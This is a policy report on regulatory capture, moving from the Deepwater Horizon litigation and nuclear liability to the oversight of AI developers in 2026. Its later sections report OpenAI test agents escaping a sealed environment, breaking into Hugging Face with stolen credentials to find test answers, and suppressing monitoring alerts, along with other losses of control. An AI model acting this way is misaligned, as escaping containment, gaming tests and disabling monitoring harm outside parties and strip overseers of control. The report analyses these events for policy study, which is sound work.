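In March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, oil and gas unexpectedly entered the well and the crew had to seal it. One BP geologist wrote afterwards that "drilling like a bat out of hell" was perhaps unwise in such a well. Another blamed a "we can get away with this" attitude and doubted that the company would learn from it. In April the rock at the bottom of the well cracked, and drilling fluid poured into the cracks. BP spent five days repairing the damage and then drilled another 100 feet with almost no margin between the pressure needed to hold back the oil and the pressure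 that would crack the rock again.

Barbier found that BP had drilled those last 100 feet for profit, and he thought the decision had set off the events that led to the blowout. The drilling left debris in the well, which damaged the pipe that BP installed next and sent the cement to the wrong place. The government's expert, Alan Huffman, called the decision one of the most dangerous he had seen in 20 years. BP's expert replied that the blowout happened days later, during a different operation. Barbier considered both experts well qualified and mostly believed Huffman.

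Both experts agreed, however, that BP had broken an MMS rule by drilling without a safe margin in October 2009, six months before the blowout. This bears on what a better regulator could have done, because MMS had a clear rule here, while many of its failures at Macondo involved missing or vague rules.

At the trial, Barbier also rejected critics' claim that BP had chosen a cheaper design for the well's inner pipe at the expense of safety. He found that BP's engineers had debated the choice thoroughly, that it was not unreasonable, and that it had not contributed to the blowout. He also found that Halliburton's cement was unstable but that its instability had not caused the accident.

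A judge's technical findings can still be wrong. Barbier concluded that poor maintenance had stopped an automatic system from closing the blind shear ram on the night of the blowout, and that the ram would otherwise have sealed the well. If he was right, an inspector who insisted on proper maintenance might have prevented most of the spill. But three months before his ruling, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, had concluded that the ram probably did close that night and punctured the drill pipe because the pipe had buckled. If the board was right, better maintenance would not have helped much. The court had more testimony under oath, while the board had its own technical staff and did not have to choose between experts hired by the parties.

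Discovery revealed much less about MMS than about the companies. As a plaintiff, the government had no interest in drawing attention to its own mistakes, and the court divided all of the fault among the three companies. MMS had approved the unusually deep cement plug, but that did not protect BP from the finding of gross negligence. The court was therefore a more useful check than it would have been if regulatory compliance were a complete defense.

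### What the companies had to change

Most of the orders concerned money, but BP's criminal plea put the company on probation for five years and required it to accept two outside monitors for four years, one for safety and one for ethics. BP also had to bring in an independent auditor to check that it was carrying out the agreement. Transocean agreed to improve its training and its maintenance of blowout preventers. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016) put the 2015 settlement into effect and lists reports BP must send to the Justice Department and documents it must post publicly.

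These changes came slowly. BP's plea took effect almost three years after the blowout, and the civil settlement became final after six. BP could spread most of its payments over about 15 years, according to Advisen. The regulator issued emergency rules on well design and testing within six months, though it did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Political pressure also got some victims paid sooner. In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims.

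### Why MMS itself was hard to sue

A fisherman who thought MMS had caused his losses by approving a dangerous well had almost no chance of winning damages from the agency. The federal government can be sued only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many suits over employees' negligence but makes an exception for decisions that involve judgment and policy. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft inspection. A fire had killed most of the people on a Brazilian airliner, and the plaintiffs argued that US officials had negligently approved the plane. The Court held that deciding how closely to check manufacturers' work was a matter of policy, so the plaintiffs could not sue over it.

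Reviewing BP's plug in less than 90 minutes would probably count as the same kind of decision. A plaintiff has a better chance if an agency broke a specific duty that left its staff no choice, as the Court confirmed in a 1988 case about a polio vaccine. MMS broke one such duty when it stopped making annual visits to some Gulf facilities, but those were low-risk production platforms, so nobody could have shown that the missed visits caused the blowout.

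Suing to make an agency enforce its rules is also difficult, so the practical alternative is to sue the company it regulates. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that judges should not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action, because officials have to decide how to use limited staff. This makes sense for an honest agency with too much to do, but it also protects an agency that goes easy on companies, since that mostly means not acting against them.

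### The $75 million cap

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited the damages a company had to pay for a spill from an offshore well. In 2010 the limit was $75 million, and it applied to lost income, damaged property and harm to natural resources. The company still had to pay the full cost of cleaning up, along with any civil and criminal penalties. The Act also left states free to impose their own liability.

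The $75 million liability cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. BP waived the cap in 2010, and Barbier's ruling would have removed it anyway. The $8.1 billion for natural resources alone was 108 times the cap. The cap did not save BP money at Macondo, but a company planning a well could still hope that it would apply after an ordinary accident.

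The exception for broken rules also lets a captured regulator weaken lawsuits. If the agency doesn't write a rule, or exempts a company from one, the company has one less rule to break and a better chance of keeping the cap on its liability. The Interior Department raised the cap to about $134 million in December 2014 to account for inflation, still a tiny fraction of the damage at Macondo.

Even without the cap, a firm could not pay more than it owns, which is the problem Shavell identified. BP could afford a settlement of this size, but a small operator with one bad well might have gone bankrupt, leaving the fishermen and the states with much less.

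### Whether the payments made drilling safer

Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the penalty "should inspire BP and its peers" to prevent another such disaster (The Washington Times, 2015). BP later put its total costs from the spill at about $65 billion, which other companies probably did not ignore. Some evidence suggests that the industry reacted. In July 2010, four large oil companies announced a $1 billion system for containing deepwater blowouts. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that insurance premiums for deepwater rigs had risen by up to 50%.

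However, both of these changes came within three months of the blowout, before any court had ruled on fault. Companies also wanted to persuade Salazar to let them drill again by showing they could stop a spill, and the new rules soon required them to have containment equipment. No similar group of companies faced the accident and the new rules without the lawsuits, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits added.

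BP's history is a reason to doubt that large payments are enough to prevent a disaster, even when combined with public disclosure and a criminal conviction. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and BP set aside more than $1 billion for the victims' claims. One plaintiff, Eva Rowe, who had lost both her parents, made the release of internal documents a condition of settling. A BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony and was still on probation when the Macondo well blew out. Perhaps the people who drilled wells learned little from a penalty over a refinery, or perhaps BP would have been even more careless without it.

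Contracts also weakened the threat of liability. BP had promised to cover Transocean's liability for pollution from the well, and in 2012 Barbier held that this promise covered compensation, but not penalties, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. Transocean's crew had helped misread the last pressure test, yet much of the resulting bill went to BP. BP also mostly insured itself. Outside insurers, with their own money at stake, might have inspected it more carefully than MMS did.

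The regulator's penalties were probably an even weaker deterrent. Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Regulatory Blowout*, first published in October 2010, that criminal fines under the offshore drilling law were capped at $100,000 a day. They thought such sums did little to discourage risk-taking in a multibillion-dollar industry. Barbier put the cost of each extra day at Macondo at about $1 million, so a manager who considered only the regulator's fines would have had good reason to hurry. A possible $65 billion loss should have outweighed the savings from hurrying, but only if the manager believed a blowout could happen.

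### Nuclear accidents and the Silkwood case

Congress arranged in advance how to pay for a huge nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors share the excess until the total reaches about $16 billion. Victims of a major release of radiation do not have to prove negligence, but they depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that limit. The system guarantees more money than a small oil company could find, and it gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. But $16 billion is only a quarter of what Macondo cost BP, and an owner whose carelessness causes an accident pays only part of the cost.

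The Act left room for ordinary lawsuits. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plutonium plant owned by Kerr-McGee, the parent of the company Maxwell later sued. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash a few days later. Federal regulators found only one violation in the episode, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples, but a jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that the punitive award interfered with the federal government's exclusive control of nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, partly because Congress had assumed when it passed Price-Anderson that victims could sue under state law. The Court sent the case back, and Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million without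 admitting liability.

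## Who staffs and controls today's AI inspectors

An MMS inspector could shut down an oil platform, and the NRC can shut down a reactor. As of late 2026, only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers among the public bodies that examine advanced AI models in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The American and British bodies, like private evaluators, can test only what developers agree to show them.

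### What each body can demand

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then gave it its current name in the autumn of 2026, after the president started calling AI "super intelligence."

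NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of its listed duties lets it demand a model or delay a release. It must also help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so like MMS it has a duty to promote the industry it examines.

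The testing center's parent, the Commerce Department, promotes the industry more openly. In March 2026 it opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to support exports of American AI. By July that office was also helping AI companies sell to federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. As of July, Congress had not written the testing center's own responsibilities into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This makes capture harder to identify than at MMS, because there is no statute to measure the center's work against.

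Press reports put the center's annual budget at $10 million or about $15 million. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's higher figure also includes half of a $10 million loan, which covers two years, from a federal technology fund.

Comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) differ for the same reason. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer put American funding at $15 million and British funding at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million, and reported that the British institute had more than three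 times as many staff.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. It advertises its "priority access to top models" and its senior hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

UK AISI's extra money and staff seem to have made a difference. OpenAI published a document describing its tests when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic did the same for its Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that these documents listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the American center. But the developers choose what goes into these documents, and the American center may have reported problems to them privately.

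The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how the office uses them.

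The Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. The office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official. The Act also provides for a panel of scientists who can warn the office about dangerous models. They must be independent of AI developers, which avoids an obvious conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know the models best. The office can demand any document from a developer, but it may still need the developer's engineers to explain what the documents mean.

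METR, a California nonprofit, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks and investigates incidents. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Donors pledged it about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program. METR says it takes no money from the leading developers.

An outside evaluator that receives no fee from AI developers still depends on them for access. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can go without their evaluations. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

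METR's personal ties have also drawn criticism. It investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

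Christiano's career shows how small this field is. He once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what their designers intend. In July 2026 Transformer described him as head of AI safety at CAISI, and by mid-September he had joined the OpenAI board. Neither Transformer nor Curi suggests that he favored OpenAI, but a strict ban on people with ties like his would have excluded one of CAISI's best-known experts.

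| Body | Yearly budget | Access to models | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Voluntary agreements | None |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million, implied by press comparisons | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand it | Orders and fines |
| METR | Donations | By invitation | None |

### The White House and the testing center in 2026

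In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House asked him to resign after four days, and some officials thought the reason was its feud with Anthropic, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account, which appeared in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It said Burns was still going through onboarding when it decided on someone else. The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

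On May 5 the department announced that CAISI would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that the department then deleted the announcement without explanation. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that White House officials had told the center to take it down while the officials finished an executive order.

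In the order he signed on June 2, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

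The center continued to publish some assessments. In July it and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The center's website also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out in mid-June. If the halt applied mainly to American models, it spared the center's testing partners public criticism, whether or not the officials intended that.

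Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center's latest reports on Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship, which the center was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

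By then Fall had resigned after three months, and the administration had not said why. The White House had also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

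In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

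### Capture, political control or weakness

Political control explains most of these events. White House officials removed the center's director, stopped its reports and tightened their control over its staff. The officials who gained influence wanted more attention to national security. If the industry had captured the center, one would expect the center to have kept a director who came from two leading developers.

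Developers compete with one another, and a decision that hurts one may help its rivals. Burns's removal was a rebuff to Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. His view may have reflected the industry's interests or a sincere belief about innovation. There is no public evidence that a company asked for Burns's dismissal or the halt in publication.

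OpenAI lobbied for a stronger center, calling in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This complicates the idea that the industry was trying to weaken its inspector, but OpenAI's support could reflect either public spirit or self-interest. The alternative was for security agencies to take over, and analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about those agencies slowing their releases. Developers would have been more comfortable with a civilian center that had no power to delay them.

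The center also seems to have been willing to tell a company no. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then made further changes.

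According to Transformer, the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Both accounts could be true, since the center may have judged the fixes firmly while other people decided what to do about them. Its judgment mattered because the Commerce Department had already used a power that the center lacks.

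The center's weakness is the other part of the explanation. Companies have little reason to capture a body they can ignore, and the White House can sideline a small office with no statutory duties at little political risk. A weak body is also likely to rely on industry for its methods. In October Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. DualChem may be a good test, as many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards were, but the center needs enough staff of its own to check.

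Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports this, since Leung advises the prime minister and her institute has more influence across government than CAISSI does. The American arrangement is more worrying because the center has also stopped publishing most of its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is changing the center's findings.

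The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center's role into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill would make the center harder to abolish or ignore, but it might not protect a director from dismissal, especially if Congress added enforcement powers like those at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Researchers have begun to study industry influence over AI policy, but have mostly catalogued how it might work. In an early account, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and sorted their answers into 15 mechanisms of influence. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine.

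These counts measure what experts worry about. An expert may mention agenda-setting because it is common or because many people were talking about it that year. The 17 experts also work in the same small field and probably read and talk to one another. The interviews took place before the American and British institutes had much of a record, so they are better evidence about lobbying over laws than about how inspectors behave.

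Birhane and colleagues (2026) worked from news coverage instead. They drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in the coverage. This is better than asking people for their impressions, because it at least ties the claims to reported events that others can check.

But journalists are more likely to report dramatic or successful attempts at influence, and they rarely learn about a private conversation between an evaluator and a former colleague. The total also depends on how broadly one defines capture, and a count of instances is much weaker than the proof Carpenter and Moss ask for. Neither study measures whether influence changed the result of an inspection. To measure that, researchers would need to have two evaluators with different ties test the same model, much as the study of credit analysts compared ratings of the same company.

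### Auditors whom developers choose or pay

Several proposals would rely on private auditors instead of a large public inspectorate. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while the government could still check compliance and bring enforcement cases. A draft federal bill described by Transformer would have the testing center license auditors and require developers to hire one, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

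State lawmakers have taken up the same idea. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Illinois' SB 315 also relies on outside auditors. Under both measures, developers would choose or pay their auditors. A register helps the state remove auditors who lie, but developers may still decline to rehire an honest auditor who finds too many problems.

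An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays auditors. In Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who reported their pollution to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen subset of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

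Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit. The factories also polluted less. The study introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

An AI law could copy all three, but the effects might be smaller. A technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get a comparable number, whereas experts still disagree about how to test an AI agent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in simple cases such as booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way. Random assignment also requires a good number of qualified auditors, and many of those available have worked for an AI developer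 or hope to.

### What the older remedies would cost

Other inspectorates have tried to depend less on industry without giving up its expertise. Most of their safeguards either require more money or make it harder to recruit staff, and AI inspectorates are short of both money and recruits.

Recusal is probably the easiest safeguard to apply. In 2010 the agency banned Gulf inspectors from visiting their former employers. The Gulf had many operators, so these inspectors still had plenty to do. That August the agency also told its district staff to disclose possible conflicts and report improper pressure from industry.

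There are far fewer leading AI developers. Suppose an AI inspectorate has 40 technical staff, 24 of whom used to work for one of four developers, six from each. Recusal would still leave 34 people to examine any one company. But if only five of the 40 can test for biological-weapons risks, and three of those came from the same developer, only two could examine that company for those risks. As the center's director, Burns would have had to withdraw from decisions about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and would have had little left to oversee.

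Rotation deals with the ties inspectors form on the job. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and generally moves them after no more than seven years. An AI evaluator who worked inside a developer would similarly get to know its staff, and would also need time to learn its internal tools. If that took six months, evaluators who moved every two years would spend a quarter of their time learning the tools, compared with about 7% for those who moved every seven. But AI changes so much in seven years that evaluators who stayed would have to relearn much of the company's technology anyway, so rotating every two or three years might take less time away from evaluation than these figures suggest.

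Higher pay would attract more recruits. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Congress allowed the Interior Department to pay some offshore engineers and scientists up to 25% more. A raise of that size would do little to help an AI inspection body recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty."

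If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in pay and overhead, the American center's $10 million would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to make the center permanent, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a similar estimate of $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged center, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Even with that money, the government could not match the best private offers, and a well-paid evaluator may still share former colleagues' outlook.

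A levy on developers could pay for this. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the National Commission wanted similar fees for offshore drilling. If five developers split a $100 million levy equally, each would pay $20 million. Congress would have to make payment compulsory, because a company that can withdraw its money can pressure its inspector. Congress would also have to decide what small developers pay, because the levy could otherwise protect the largest companies from competition.

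Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. Such a body could pay well and would attract experts more easily. But the industry would both fund and lead it, so its independence would depend heavily on who appointed its board.

A cooling-off period, which bars former officials from the industry for a time, would make recruiting harder. Federal law already stops many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can still take a job with a company they regulated. For example, a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $200,000 in government would give up $1.6 million in pay by spending two years in government. If she then had to spend a year in other work at $300,000, the total would rise to $2.3 million.

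The government could pay her during the extra year, but many people would still refuse. Limiting the ban to companies she had examined would not help much, because in two years she might have examined all of the leading ones. There is some reason to accept this drawback, given the evidence that officials favor likely employers, but there is also evidence that the prospect of a private job attracts able people, which is a reason for caution, particularly at a body that plans to rely on staff who serve short tours.

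Selling shares removes a more direct conflict of interest. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and the NRC forbids many of its staff to own shares in companies on a prohibited list. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, and a privately held developer can restrict when and to whom researchers sell them. A recruit might have to wait months for a permitted sale or give up unvested shares. The government can defer the capital gains tax for officials who must sell, but it does not replace the shares they forfeit.

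Some good candidates would turn down the job on those terms. But an evaluator who owned $5 million of a developer's stock would lose $500,000 if a critical report reduced the price by 10%, more than twice the government salary in the example above. The evaluator could recuse themselves from reports on that developer, but a report on its closest competitor could also move the developer's stock price. For evaluators with large holdings in a developer, requiring a sale is worth the loss of some recruits.

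## Whether outside lawsuits can check AI developers and their inspectors

An attorney general can demand documents that CAISSI can only request, without recruiting anyone from the AI industry. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its most advanced models. The case is a good test of whether outside litigators can do some of the work of a stronger inspectorate, although no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

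### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Agents running on these models (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) exploited a previously unknown software flaw. They then moved through the company's research network to a computer connected to the internet, KQED reported. They broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials. OpenAI says the agents were taking a test and targeted Hugging Face because it might have the answers.

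According to California, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, OpenAI's monitoring missed an attack by its own software. The company announced the incident on July 21 and in August called it a "warning shot" for the world.

### California's claims

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta first claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a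 whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The first claim suits lawyers who are not engineers, because they can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its records show. The nuisance claim is harder because a judge would have to decide how much danger is acceptable when a company tests a model, which is close to what a specialist inspectorate would do.

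Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But if it counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. A California trial judge used this approach in a case against Johnson & Johnson over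 pelvic mesh implants, counting misleading marketing communications separately, and a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties in 2022.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," but these were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and nobody has shown that all of them were cyberattacks. An agent that got around a filter for a minute might count the same as one that broke into another company. A developer that looks harder for such failures will find more of them. The attack was therefore not OpenAI's only loss of control, but we can't tell from the count whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors.

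OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Bonta's lawyers point to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier incident bears on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. When OpenAI learned of it matters a lot, because a warning that nobody had noticed would be evidence of poor monitoring, not recklessness.

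### The fight over the subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued about seven weeks later. His lawyers say OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. They also accuse it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

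OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hold many meetings and still withhold the documents that matter. A judge can settle this kind of dispute by reading the requests and the replies. A CAISSI official who got the same reply could only complain or decline to test the company's next model.

The company's main public reply was that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers had found. Bonta's own earlier statements offer some support for this. In September he and other attorneys general wrote to Congress about serious incidents at several leading developers, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). However, similar failures at other companies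 would not make OpenAI's public statements any more accurate.

### Where the state got its facts

A second enforcer adds most when it has its own sources of evidence, but so far California has relied mostly on OpenAI. The company published a detailed technical report on the attack and commissioned an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA. It also supplied some of the most damaging later evidence. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta used both reports against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

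Some information came from other sources, none of it from a government inspection. Hugging Face noticed the attack. Bonta's lawyers quote current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

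The lawyers state their facts "based on information and belief," the standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not claim to know firsthand. The Florida Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI earlier in the year, claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. This is normal at the start of a lawsuit, but it means neither state has yet shown that it can find out much that OpenAI doesn't want to reveal.

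The best evidence that an outside investigation helps is the figure of 80 losses of control, which the state says comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. Discovery could add much more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that it might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened." Discovery did that in the BP litigation. But OpenAI could settle first, and then the public would see only what the settlement required the company to disclose.

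Employees are probably the most promising independent source of information. Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. An engineer who knew of an unreported escape could tell him directly, much as Bobby Maxwell took what he knew about unpaid royalties to court.

### The other suits

Other plaintiffs have asked for more drastic orders than California. Florida sued on June 1, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its ten counts concern harm to ChatGPT's users and the public, including the chatbot's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University. Eight more states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt themselves or others. On November 12, four nonprofits sued five developers at once.

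| Plaintiff | Defendants | Main complaint | Most notable order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Harm to users, including children | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence | No self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business | Risk of catastrophe | No models more capable than the current ones |
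| California, November 2026 | OpenAI | Agents attacked outside systems | Monitoring and secure testing |

Florida asked for outside oversight in a separate motion in September, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the judge granted it, the court would in effect create a small AI inspectorate for one company. Most of the people qualified to staff it would be the same people CAISSI has trouble recruiting.

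The eight states' demand would be hard to enforce. A court order must state clearly what a company may not do, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. California's request is more practical, because an expert can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet.

The suits about users are also less useful as a check on dangerous testing, because they might make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without changing how OpenAI contains an unreleased model. National Law Review points out that even in these suits, plaintiffs usually have to show a specific defect and a better design under product-liability law, but often nobody knows precisely why a model gave a particular answer.

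### Hired law firms and contingency fees

California's complaint lists Bonta and eight lawyers from his office, but no private firm. States often hire private firms for large cases and pay them a contingency fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. This lets a small office sue a rich company without paying lawyers up front. In the 1990s many states used such firms against tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

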